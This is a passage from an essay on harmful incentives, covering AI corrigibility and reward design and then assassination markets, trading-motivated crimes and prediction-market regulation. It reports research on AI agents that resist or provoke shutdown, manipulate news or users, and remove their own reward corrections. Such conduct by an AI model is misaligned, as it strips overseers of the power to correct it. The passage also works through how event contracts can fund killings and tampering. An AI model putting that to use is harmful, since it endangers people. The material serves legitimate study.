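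*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) models a system with a shutdown button. The system acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Its score comes from an ordinary utility function, U_N, unless they press the button, in which case it comes from another function, U_S, that rewards shutting down. If shutting down scores too little, the system does better by preventing a press. If it scores too much, the system does better by causing one, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to make the programmers press the button.

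Their remedy is to add a correction to the score after a press:

correction = expected U_N if nobody presses − expected U_S if somebody presses

Both expectations take the system's first action as given. If ordinary work would bring 10 on average and shutting down brings 2, the correction is 8, and the system expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that the system still shuts down after a press, because its second action cannot change the correction. They also prove that it will not give up any ordinary utility to make a press more or less likely.

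The correction is similar to last-price settlement. The contract's price of 0.059 was its value given that nobody kills the leader. Similarly, the system's expected score is the value of its work given that nobody presses the button. The system therefore acts as though nobody will ever press it, which has some bad consequences.

One is that the system won't give up anything to be able to shut down properly. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system writing software for heavy machinery on a construction project. Making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take a little time. The system won't take that time, however dangerous the runaway machines would be and however heavily U_S penalises them, because the correction makes up for the penalty.

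The system can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction raises the score after tails to 10 as well. Like the refund rule, this correction compensates for a loss at a value that ignores the bad news, which gives the loser a reason to trigger the compensation.

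Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about what the system's actions cause might fix the coin problem. They are less hopeful about fixing the machinery problem, because compensating for lost utility is central to the method.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example that already includes a penalty for a harm. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to guests old enough to drink, and later sells drinks at the bar. Half the guests are under age, and judging age by looks gives the right answer two times in three. The robot loses a point if it asks for ID. Humans check 1% of guests, and the robot also loses a point if they find it made the wrong decision. At the bar, it gains a point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses one for serving a guest without.

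A robot that maximises the total gives everyone a wristband. This earns it 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it judged guests by their looks. The penalty for wrong wristbands still applies, but drink sales are worth far more.

One remedy adds a correction when the robot moves from the door to the bar, cancelling the reward it is about to earn from drinks because of the wristbands it gave out. Under this remedy, the robot judges guests at the door by their looks and serves anyone wearing a wristband at the bar, including the teenagers who looked old enough. Another remedy bases the reward for each drink on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. That depends on the guest's age, which the robot can't change, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

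These methods need an accurate model of the world, and the paper assumes that the robot has one. In the bar example, giving a wristband to a guest who looks under age, rather than refusing one, raises the expected penalty by only about 0.0033 points, while the drink earns almost a full point. If the correction fails to cancel even half a percent of the drink reward, the robot will again give everyone a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that a robot that deleted the correction would expect no gain or loss from doing so, and the reward therefore gives it no reason to keep the correction.

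### Ignoring what an action gains through the harm

A designer can leave out of the reward whatever an action earns through the harm, instead of compensating the system for one event. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do this for "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs.

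The designer draws a causal diagram and marks the delicate variable, then chooses a default way of acting and estimates how that variable would develop under it. The system scores each possible action by the reward it would bring if the delicate variable followed that estimate. An action may still earn reward in other ways, but it earns nothing by changing the delicate variable.

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, which makes that path worthless, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. The researchers consider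 this an advantage because the agent can still adapt to events it did not plan.

An exchange could in principle treat a leader's life in the same way, by settling the regime-change contract on whether the regime would have fallen if nobody had killed the leader. The killer would then gain nothing through the death. But somebody would have to decide what would have happened, and no later event could prove them right or wrong. AI designers have a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, even experiments cannot reveal these path-specific effects without further assumptions. A designer can compute them in a simulation, which can run the same world twice.

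Their second test used a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so ordinary training gradually changed their tastes. The path-specific objective slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. Removing the incentive did not remove the harm, just as the factory killed fish without earning anything from their deaths. The method is safe only if the system does little damage without an incentive to, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove.

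A designer can always remove an incentive by removing enough of the reward, as the exchange could by closing the market. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that deleting every reward from the system's planning reliably makes it indifferent, but also disconnects its behaviour from its task.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

An AI system that only answers questions, often called an oracle, can still affect the world through its answers. If it predicts that a company will do well, investors may make the prediction come true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding such a system only when nobody sees its answer.

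On a small, random share of occasions, a machine hides the system's answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy. On all other occasions, the operators switch the system off without reward before anyone reads the answer. The system cannot earn reward by influencing readers, because nobody reads the answers that earn reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with a double diagram of the actual world and the one where nobody reads the answer, in which the actual world has no effect on the reward.

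Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company heading for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on predictions nobody read, but not on the ones people did read. The only public prediction that would have come true for that company was 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), and nothing in its training pushed the network toward it.

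So the answers describe a world in which nobody received them. People may want this from a warning, since they can learn what will happen if they do nothing, but it causes a systematic error in a published profit forecast.

This is less demanding than a path-specific objective because the designer doesn't need to know how readers would react. But the hidden cases have to be real. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must actually try the treatment when the answer stays hidden. The scoring machine must also resist tampering, and the operators must not ask a second system the same question after the first answer is hidden. The first system might anticipate this and predict what will happen once people have read the second system's answer.

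### Paying forecasters who could cause the harm

Paying for accurate forecasts can create the same motive to cause harm as selling a contract. A scoring rule bases the payment on the forecast and the outcome, and it is proper if an honest forecast earns the most on average. The quadratic rule, for instance, pays 1 minus the square of the error. A forecaster who gives a terrorist attack an 80% chance earns 0.96 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Research on proper rules has mostly set this problem aside. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying "can influence the predicted event".

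Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, drop that assumption. Besides terrorism, they mention a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully, where an employee might profit from sabotaging the launch. They characterise all the proper scoring rules that avoid rewarding such actions.

For example, the quadratic rule can include a bonus of b whenever there is no attack. An honest forecast still earns the most on average, as long as the forecast itself doesn't affect whether an attack happens. A forecaster who has announced probability r gains nothing from an attack if b is at least 2r − 1, so a bonus of one dollar is enough for every possible forecast. With that bonus, the 80% forecaster earns $1.36 without an attack and $0.96 with one.

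This becomes expensive when many people could cause the harm. Ordinary mechanisms can split one prize among all the forecasters, but the safe version must give each forecaster a separate stake in the harm not happening, so with 100 forecasters the dollar bonuses cost up to $100. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a safe mechanism with n forecasters must cost the payer on the order of n times as much as an unsafe one. They find a similar result when the payer's interests are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

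A payer could avoid all bad incentives by paying nobody, so the comparison is meaningful only if the mechanism rewards information. In an erratum, Shi and colleagues say that a rule provides incentive c if every fixed, uninformative forecast can fall short of the best expected payment by at least c. The quadratic rule provides an incentive of 0.25, with or without the bonus.

The bonus works because the money comes from outside. Traders on an exchange can only win money from one another, but an outside payer can give all of them a reason to prevent the harm. The bonus must still outweigh what they could earn elsewhere. Losing a one-dollar bonus would not deter the speculator who stood to make $150,000 from a falling currency.

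### When the forecast decides what happens

Forecasters can also do damage through their forecasts alone. Suppose a company asks how likely each of two plans is to succeed and carries out the one with the better forecast. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.1. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.76 if the company chooses A and 0.91 if it chooses B, because B's failure is easier to predict. The forecaster can therefore gain by claiming that A has a probability of 0.05 and reporting B honestly. The company then chooses B, and nobody finds out whether A would have succeeded.

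A market that guides choices in this way is called a decision market. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that the problem is general. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), they showed that a fully informed trader with no other interest in the decision may gain by getting a worse option chosen. The formal version in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) is that no symmetric scoring rule reliably rewards honesty when the payer always picks the option with the best forecast.

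The payer can restore honesty by choosing at random, giving every option some chance. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, by Chen and Kash, studies forecasts made for decisions. *Beyond Self-Resolution* credits Chen and Kash with showing that full honesty requires this kind of randomising. The payer also has to divide each score by the probability of the option chosen, as *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains. If the company would choose plan B one time in a hundred, it must multiply the score by 100 when it does. It must also be willing to carry out B, which would be unacceptable if B were a disaster.

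*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids the disaster by having forecasters compete. In the simplest case, two forecasters with the same information each receive their own score minus the other's. If both are honest, each expects zero whichever plan the company picks. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the company towards a plan whose outcome is easy to predict, because the rival can predict it just as easily. The company can then always choose the plan it prefers. It still has to randomise to get honest forecasts for plans it does not choose, but the paper shows that it can leave catastrophic plans out of the randomisation.

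All this assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts with their own stake in the decision. One answer is to compensate them for that stake, but a payer can't offset an expert's currency trades without knowing about them.

People sometimes react to a forecast in ways that nobody controls. If a newspaper's AI system predicts a bank run, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of influence and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in a two-outcome model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem more generally and counts a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning it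 equals the event's probability once people have heard the forecast.

Their bank example has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The quadratic rule pays 0.91 on average for both the 10% and the 90% forecast, so a forecaster has no financial reason to prefer the one in which the bank will probably survive.

The best-paid forecast is usually not honest. Suppose that raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the real probability of a run by 2 points, and that the only honest forecast is 80%. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster does best by announcing 90%, which raises the real probability to 82%. Paying for accuracy therefore adds two points of risk. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some such case, even when the real probability moves less than the forecast does. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-paid forecast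 is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

The no-harm bonus from the terrorism example would now affect the forecaster's honesty, because the forecast can change whether the bonus is paid. With a bonus of $1, the forecaster does best by announcing about 73% when the real probability is about 79%. A bonus of $0.60 would make 80% the best answer, but the payer would have to know that answer already to choose the bonus.

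With only two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on the forecast's influence. They prove that any rule with such small errors must have extremely uneven stakes. For example, millions of dollars might depend on an expert's accuracy near a probability of two thirds, but only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, such as a leader being killed, leaving peacefully or staying, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the quadratic rule led to an average distance of 0.10 between the forecast and the real probabilities.

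They suggest changing the training instead. At each step, the trainer holds the real probabilities fixed, adjusts the forecast to match them, and then lets people react to the new forecast. The system never gains by changing the probabilities, and under suitable conditions it ends at an honest forecast. Which forecast it ends at depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a system that starts just below 60% settles at 10%, and one that starts just above it settles at 90%.

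## Assassination markets: the arguments since 1995 and the crimes that test them

Jim Bell began posting his essay *Assassination Politics* online in 1995, fourteen years before Shi and colleagues designed payments for forecasters that would give nobody a reason to commit the crime being forecast. Bell proposed paying for forecasts to give people that reason. His essay describes an organisation that offers a cash prize to anyone who correctly predicts the date of a named official's death. Members of the public add to the prize anonymously, and nobody asks the winner how they knew the date.

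### A bounty described as a prize

Bell thought the scheme would be legal. The donors would be "merely offering gifts" to a successful predictor, and the winner would get the money even if the official had died of natural causes. The organisation would not know whom it was paying or whether anyone had committed a crime.

This is a very pure case of relabelling, because the prize for a forecast rewards the killer exactly as a fee for the killing would. Bell doesn't use the new label consistently. Elsewhere in the essay, he calculates that if one American in a thousand gave a dollar, the official would have "a $250,000 bounty on his head".

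The entry fee makes the purpose even clearer. To deter random guesses, Bell suggested charging each entrant perhaps a thousandth of the prize. An official aged 50 might have about 10,000 days left to live, so a random date would have a one in 10,000 chance of being right. With a prize of $250,000, an entrant would pay $250 for a random guess worth $25 on average. Entering makes financial sense only for someone with a better than one in a thousand chance of naming the day. A killer would have that chance, and the official's doctor might too if the official were dying. A sponsor who wanted forecasts would want entrants who are good at estimating life expectancy, but this fee keeps nearly all of them out.

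Bell's moral defence was that the targets would be officials who had violated people's rights. The essay predicts that few people above the level of county commissioner would risk staying in office, and that wars would end once leaders' own lives were also at risk. But the payment rule does not require the victim to have done anything wrong. Timothy May, a retired Intel engineer, had already noted this problem in the *Cyphernomicon* (1994), a long collection of notes on cryptography and politics, where he wrote that "nearly anyone who is controversial" could attract enough contributions.

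May had been writing about such markets since 1988, the date May gave for *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*. It predicts that anonymous computerised trading will make possible "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion", but that these markets will not stop the technology from spreading. May's disapproval had limits. Reason's *Markets in Assassination?* (2018) quotes a passage in which May would "not be sorry" to see the markets used against politicians, including most members of Congress. In a 1997 message about anonymous contract killings, May complained that people were crediting Bell with inventing "these kinds of markets". May seems to have regarded Bell's prize, fairly, as one more way of hiring a killer.

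### The Pentagon's market and Hanson's replies

In July 2003 the US Defense Department was about to open the Policy Analysis Market, funded by its research agency, DARPA. The market would have let people trade contracts on events in the Middle East so that analysts could use the prices as forecasts. Its website gave examples of what people might bet on, including the overthrow of the king of Jordan and the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat.

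Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the plan on 28 July, mostly as indecent and wasteful (*Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003). Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel about it. Wyden wanted anyone who knew of a coming attack to call the FBI instead of buying contracts.

Wyden also asked why terrorists wouldn't bet, either to mislead the authorities or to raise money for al-Qaeda. This was the only objection about incentives, and even here Wyden was mostly thinking of terrorists betting on attacks they had already planned. Neither senator spent much time on the possibility that the market would cause an attack. The department cancelled the project the next day. The Washington Times (2003) reported that DARPA's director, Tony Tether, listed manipulation by terrorists among the project's unsolved problems. Soon afterwards,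 Sukumaran (2004) noted in the journal *Strategic Analysis* that the market resembled Bell's scheme.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose research had inspired the market, answered Wyden in an interview for Bailey's *Betting On Terror* (2003). He said a terrorist who traded would be "giving up information to gain money", much like an informant who takes a bribe.

The comparison is imperfect because an intelligence service can pay an informant for a warning that prevents an attack, while a contract on the attack pays its dollar only if the attack happens. If the police notice the price rising and stop the plot, the terrorist loses the bet. The terrorist could sell at the higher price before then, but anyone still holding the contract would have a reason to want the attack to succeed. The reply also leaves out anyone who plans an attack because the contract exists.

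Hanson dealt with that person in a 2006 book chapter, *Foul Play in Information Markets*, which points out that ordinary securities already let people profit from disasters. Airline shares fell on 11 September 2001, and shares in the maker of Tylenol fell in 1982 after someone poisoned bottles of the painkiller. Yet Hanson knew of nobody who had used financial markets to profit from such sabotage. *Foul Play in Information Markets* suggests that people with the skill to commit sabotage seldom have the money to bet on it, and that they and potential backers risk exposure when they look for each other. Prices also move for many unrelated reasons, so a saboteur would need to commit a series of acts to be fairly sure of a profit, and few people are in a position to do that.

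Prediction markets seemed even less attractive to a saboteur because so little money changed hands on them. This part of the argument is now much weaker. By March 2026, people had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel on a particular day, according to Fabian's *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026).

The argument from ordinary securities is harder to assess, because a share price is usually a poor way to bet on one person's death. Suppose a chief executive's death would cut the company's share price by 5%. To make $80,000 by selling shares short, a killer would need a position of $1.6 million, and good news about the company could wipe out the gain. In the earlier example, the contract on the leader's death made the same $80,000 from a stake of $20,000, and unrelated news could not wipe out the gain. So even if killers have always ignored the stock market,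 they might not ignore event contracts. The chapter partly accepts this, noting that people have committed murder for life insurance and inferring that sabotage for profit is possible when one person can take a large enough stake in something they can influence directly.

Hanson also proposed ways to limit the danger, such as capping each person's position according to what they would lose if the harm occurred. In the chapter's example, a company runs a market on whether a project will finish on time, and an employee on the project stands to gain $200 in reputation if it does. The company lets the employee pay $50 for an asset that returns $100 if the project is late. The employee then ends up $150 ahead if the project is on time and $50 ahead if it is late, so sabotage would still cost them $100.

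This works because the company can estimate the employee's stake. A public exchange can't estimate the stake that thousands of strangers have in a foreign leader's survival. Some of them may already want the leader dead, and even one contract would add to that motive. Hanson suggests giving people with no stake a bonus if the project succeeds, an idea Shi and colleagues later developed. He also acknowledges that anyone with a second account could get around a cap.

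Another proposal is to let investigators see who made which trades, which requires knowing who the traders are. Kalshi has to verify its customers' identities. On Polymarket, according to Sethi, anyone can see the trades, but even the exchange does not know the traders' real names.

### Death contracts that nobody could remove

Augur, a betting system that launched in July 2018, ran as software on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone could propose a bet, and there was no operator who could refuse it. Within about two weeks, people were betting on whether named politicians and celebrities would be killed. One contract specified "killed, not die of natural causes or accidents", according to CoinDesk's *The First Augur Assassination Markets Have Arrived*. This reverses a harm exclusion rule, since the contract pays only if the death is a killing.

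CoinDesk explains how such a bet can work as a bounty. Someone who wants a person dead bets a large sum that the person will live, and a killer takes the other side. If the funder offers "yes" contracts at $0.01, the killer can buy 100,000 of them for $1,000 and collect $100,000. If nobody kills the target, the funder keeps the $1,000, whereas Bell's donors gave their money away.

A loyal supporter who is certain that the person will survive might make the same offer, and would then be funding a bounty without meaning to. A killer would have no reason to care why the offer was made, so an exchange that tried to ban bounties by looking for murderous intent would miss much of the danger.

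Augur had a possible safeguard, which was that the users who reported outcomes, called reporters, could declare a contract "invalid". But their earnings depended on reporting what the holders of Augur's tokens would accept, so the safeguard depended on how strongly the majority of holders objected to murder. The developers had given up their power to shut the system down.

Little seems to have come of the 2018 panic over assassination markets. Reason traced it to one person who had bet, apparently as a joke, on whether Donald Trump would survive the year. It added that the officials named in a 2013 online bounty scheme, including Barack Obama and the central banker Ben Bernanke, were still alive five years later. Bloomberg Opinion's *Next on the Blockchain* argued that there was no "massive pent-up demand for murder" waiting for somebody to organise it.

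Bloomberg Opinion is probably right that most people who could kill for money would refuse. Still, Augur's record is weak evidence for this, because the sums were small. CoinDesk counted nearly $1.5 million staked on more than 600 markets, or about $2,500 each, including bets on football and the weather. The bounty on Bernanke was much larger, just over $1 million at 2018 bitcoin prices, but a killer would have had to attack a well-protected official and then trust an anonymous website to pay.

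### Is every market on a leader an assassination market?

Guillory and Zimmermann extend the worry to contracts that never mention death. They claim that nearly every market on who holds power or appears in public is "technically an assassination market", because a person has to be alive to stay in office, give a speech or keep a job. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, a path runs from the killer's decision through the death to the payment.

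A contract on a correlated outcome can reward a killing surprisingly well. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether a senator will speak at a conference on Friday. The senator almost certainly will, so "yes" trades at $0.97 and "no" at $0.03. Someone who buys 100,000 "no" contracts for $3,000 and kills the senator on Thursday gains $97,000. The more certain the appearance seems, the less the bet costs. This also weakens Hanson's point about capital, because a killer who needs only $3,000 doesn't have to find a backer. Guillory and Zimmermann, quoted by Sethi, give a related warning that attackers could profit "anonymously and without intermediaries".

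But the profit from such a killing could be small. Few people would bet on a conference speech, so a killer might find only a few hundred contracts for sale at 0.03. A vice-president who would inherit the presidency, or a child named in a will, also gains from somebody's death, but we would not normally call either arrangement an assassination market. Markets on public figures are more worrying than wills because any stranger can buy in, possibly anonymously, and choose the size of the stake.

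Whether a killer would profit also depends on the contract's settlement rules. Exchanges differ in how they treat a death, as the writer Molly White has noted. If a death caused the senator contract to settle at the last price, the killer would get $3,000 back and gain nothing, unless they had pushed the price up first. Guillory and Zimmermann have identified a very wide class of questions that could reward a killing, but how many actual contracts would do so depends on their settlement rules and on how much money people have bet.

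### People who caused harm in order to profit

The closest case Hanson could find in 2006 was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. In 2002 Duronio spent about $20,000 on options that would pay if the company's shares fell, then set off a destructive program on a thousand of its computers. The program did $3 million in damage, but backup systems saved the data, the share price did not fall, and Duronio was soon arrested.

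In a much more serious case, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund in April 2017, injuring a player and a police officer. The bomber, whom German reports called Sergej W., had borrowed money and bought options that would rise in value if the club's shares fell. The Dortmund regional court found that he had planned the attack to bring down the share price and profit from the options. In November 2018 it convicted him of 28 attempted murders and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

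Prosecutors said he had hoped to make up to about half a million euros. The shares fell far too little for that, which supports Hanson's view that share prices are an unreliable way to profit from sabotage. The police also caught him within ten days, partly because of his trades, some of which he placed over the team hotel's internet connection. But the case contradicts the idea that saboteurs need a backer, since he supplied both the money and the bombs. A football club is also an unusual company, because so much of its value depends on a couple of dozen people who travel together. And since he used ordinary options, a ban on event contracts would not have affected him.

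### People who may only have known

Someone who learns of a planned attack and bets on it may be committing a crime, and may have let people die by keeping quiet, but the attack would have happened without the bet. Evidence of such trading can show that information leaked and how much a market pays for a harm, but not that the market caused the harm.

Even the evidence of leaks has often failed under scrutiny. In 2006 the economist Allen Poteshman published a statistical study of options on American and United Airlines before the September 2001 attacks. Purchases of put options, which gain value when a share falls, had been unusually high, and Poteshman considered this consistent with advance knowledge. Investigators for the 9/11 Commission, however, had explained the trading by identifying who was behind it. A single American institution with no ties to al-Qaeda had bought 95% of the United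 puts on 6 September, as part of a strategy that also involved buying 115,000 shares in American. Much of the trading in American's options followed a tip in a newsletter.

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, two law professors, Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts, reported that short selling of Israeli shares had jumped in the days before the attack. They initially estimated that short sellers of one bank's shares had gained 3.2 billion shekels, but they had mistaken prices in agorot, which are hundredths of a shekel, for prices in shekels. The corrected figure was about 32 million shekels. The Tel Aviv exchange, which quotes prices in agorot, also rejected the suggestion that the trading was suspicious.

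The best evidence that people trade on secret plans for violence comes from the Cold War. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011), Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu studied companies whose property foreign governments had nationalised, and which stood to get it back if a US-backed coup succeeded. They used declassified documents to find the dates on which US officials had secretly authorised coups. In the four days after an authorisation, the share price of a fully nationalised company rose on average 9% more than expected. These early rises accounted for more of the total gain than the coups themselves did.

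Prices showed no such effect for the operations against Cuba, which had been widely publicised and badly run. This makes it more likely that the other rises came from trading by people with reliable inside information. The study therefore confirms that people can profit from regime change by trading ordinary securities, as Hanson said, and that somebody did. It doesn't show whether any of the buyers had pushed for the coups, or whether officials would have approved fewer of them if nobody had been able to trade.

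The six accounts that made $1.2 million betting on the date of the 2026 strikes on Iran raise the same question. Sethi thinks they may all have belonged to one person. Although it is hard to believe that anyone started a war for that sum, the contracts paid according to the exact day, and more people could move a strike by a day than could order one. An adviser or planner with a large bet on Saturday would have a reason to argue against striking on Friday.

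US prosecutors charged a special forces soldier who took part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with using classified information to win more than $400,000 on Polymarket, according to Orato's *Prediction markets pay dividends on war & people's misery* (2026). If the charge is true, the soldier bet on an operation that they helped to carry out. Soldiers follow orders, so the operation would presumably have gone ahead without the bet. But a soldier who stood to win $400,000 from a capture might accept more risk to bystanders to make sure it succeeded, and no trading record would reveal that.

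### Threats and tampering over settlement

A trader who can't affect an event may be able to affect the report or measurement that settles the contract. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Polymarket's contract on an Iranian strike that day excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted, so "yes" would win if a missile had caused the explosion, but "no" could still win if the explosion had come from the debris of an interception.

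People who had bet on "no" began asking Fabian to change the story. The first messages were polite but oddly insistent. Someone then circulated a forged reply in which Fabian agreed to a correction, and another bettor offered a fellow journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him to change the story. On 15 March a man calling himself Haim wrote that Fabian was about to cost a group of bettors $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. Haim also mentioned details about Fabian's supposed neighbourhood, parents and family. The Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages, according to its story *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

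Fabian did not change the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

A few weeks later, the suspected target was a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, the only one Polymarket used to settle its bets on the daily temperature in Paris. Euronews (2026) reported that on 6 April the reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, although other sources showed nothing similar. One user who had bet on a high reading made almost €30,000. A second spike followed later in the month. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that total betting for each of the two days was more than double the usual amount.

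Technicians inspected the station, and Météo-France, the French weather service, then filed a complaint with the airport police. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported for CNN that a French weather association suspected a betting scam. The trader deleted their account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, according to NPR (2026). In late April the police had still not established what happened, and online theories about a lighter or a hairdryer were unconfirmed.

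Both episodes resemble the farmer who tampers with the rain gauge. A trader could influence the payment through the report or the sensor, without affecting the missile or the weather. An exclusion for death or terrorism would not have prevented this, because a temperature contract names no harm. In Fabian's case, a clause about interceptions added to the pressure by making a large sum depend on a detail that very few people had reported. An exchange could reduce the pressure by settling contracts on several independent sources. If it used the middle reading from three temperature sensors, for example, a cheat would have to heat two of them.

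### What a handful of cases can show about frequency

The Dortmund case proves that a person will sometimes try to kill for a trading profit. It is little help in estimating how often, because nobody knows how many people have had a similar opportunity. Suppose that 200 people had a large enough bet and the ability to cause the harm, and that one in a thousand such people would do it. There would be an 82% chance of seeing no cases. If the rate were one in a hundred, that chance would be 13%. Finding no cases among 200 people would therefore be fairly good evidence against the higher rate but almost no evidence against the lower one. For a crime as serious as murder, even the lower rate could be intolerable once millions of people are trading.

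The count of known cases is also unreliable. The Dortmund bomber left letters at the scene that blamed Islamists. Had the police believed them, the attack would have been recorded as terrorism, and Hanson's claim would still seem to have no serious exception. False positives are common too, as the airline options show, so counting every burst of suspicious trading as a crime would make the total far too high.

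There seems to be no documented case of someone killing to profit from an event contract, but until the recent growth in trading, most such markets were small or did not exist, and a contract seldom had enough money in it to tempt anybody. The threats to Fabian and the first Paris spike came within a month of each other. These are too few incidents to show a trend, though they fit what we would expect from the remaining gain. Sending a threat or warming a sensor is far easier than murder and carries a much lighter sentence, so people should be willing to try it for much smaller sums.

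## Live prediction markets: exclusion clauses in use and the US rule of 2026

When Ali Khamenei was killed on 28 February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket each had a contract listed on him being "out as Supreme Leader". Kalshi's contract had a death clause, so Kalshi paid holders the last market price before the killing. Polymarket counted his death as leaving office and paid "yes" holders in full.

If "yes" contracts had traded at $0.40 on both exchanges just before the killing, 1,000 of them would have paid $1,000 on Polymarket and $400 on Kalshi. The same number of "no" contracts would have paid nothing on Polymarket and $600 on Kalshi.

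The comparison can help show whether ordinary traders understood the clause. Those who did should have paid less for "yes" on Kalshi, where a death would never bring the full dollar, while traders who overlooked the clause would have seen two identical bets. The comparison can't show whether the clause would deter a killer, because Khamenei died on the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, and neither government is likely to have planned an attack around what an exchange would pay.

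Some customers sued Kalshi over the settlement. Their lawsuit is weak evidence of what most traders believed, because people who missed a full payout have a reason to say they expected one. Still, traders could easily take a title about whether a leader will be "out" to include his death. People had traded about $54 million on the Kalshi contract, but that isn't the amount at stake when Khamenei died, because trading volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands.

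Kalshi also gave refunds, and later added its treatment of deaths to its rulebook through the filing that DeFi Rate reported. Refunds that nobody expected can't have tempted anyone to cause a death. But if traders come to expect an exchange to cover their losses after a killing, a last-price clause begins to work like the refund rule, under which a killing helps anyone whose bet has lost value.

### A contract about the wrong person

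A death clause has to cover any death that could decide the contract, even if the contract is about someone else. In 2025, rumours about President Donald Trump's health moved the prices of contracts that did not mention death. On Kalshi, "Vance out as Vice President" rose from about 6% to above 15%. If Trump died, J.D. Vance would become president and so stop being vice-president.

At $0.06 each, 100,000 of these contracts would cost $6,000, though an order that large would probably push up the price. If the president died and the contract counted Vance's promotion as leaving the job, they would pay $100,000. The $94,000 gain is larger than the $80,000 from the invented contract on a leader's death, because the link to the death was less obvious and the contract was cheaper. A clause covering only Vance's own death would not prevent this gain.

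The price rise is good evidence that traders saw the connection. They could see it without agreeing on how likely the president was to die, and some may have been thinking that he might resign because of illness, which would also make Vance president. The price rise doesn't show that anyone able to harm the president was tempted to do so.

The rise also suggests a much easier way to make money. Someone who bought 100,000 contracts at $0.06 and sold them at $0.15 would have made $9,000 without anybody dying. A trader could try to cause such a rise by inventing a rumour, and a death clause wouldn't prevent this because the trader would sell before settlement. The CFTC had a similar worry in 2023, when it blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, partly because they "could incentivize the spread of misinformation".

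### When a contract "involves" a harm

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures trading, lets the CFTC prohibit certain event contracts that "involve" unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The meaning of "involve", which Congress did not define, largely determines how far the law reaches beyond contracts on the harm itself.

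The CFTC used to read the word "involve" broadly. Under its older regulation, it asked whether a contract might "involve, relate to, or reference" a listed activity. In its 2023 order against Kalshi, it reasoned that "involve" could also cover contracts with "a different connection" to a listed activity. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal judge, Jia Cobb, ruled that "involve" refers to the event people are trading on.

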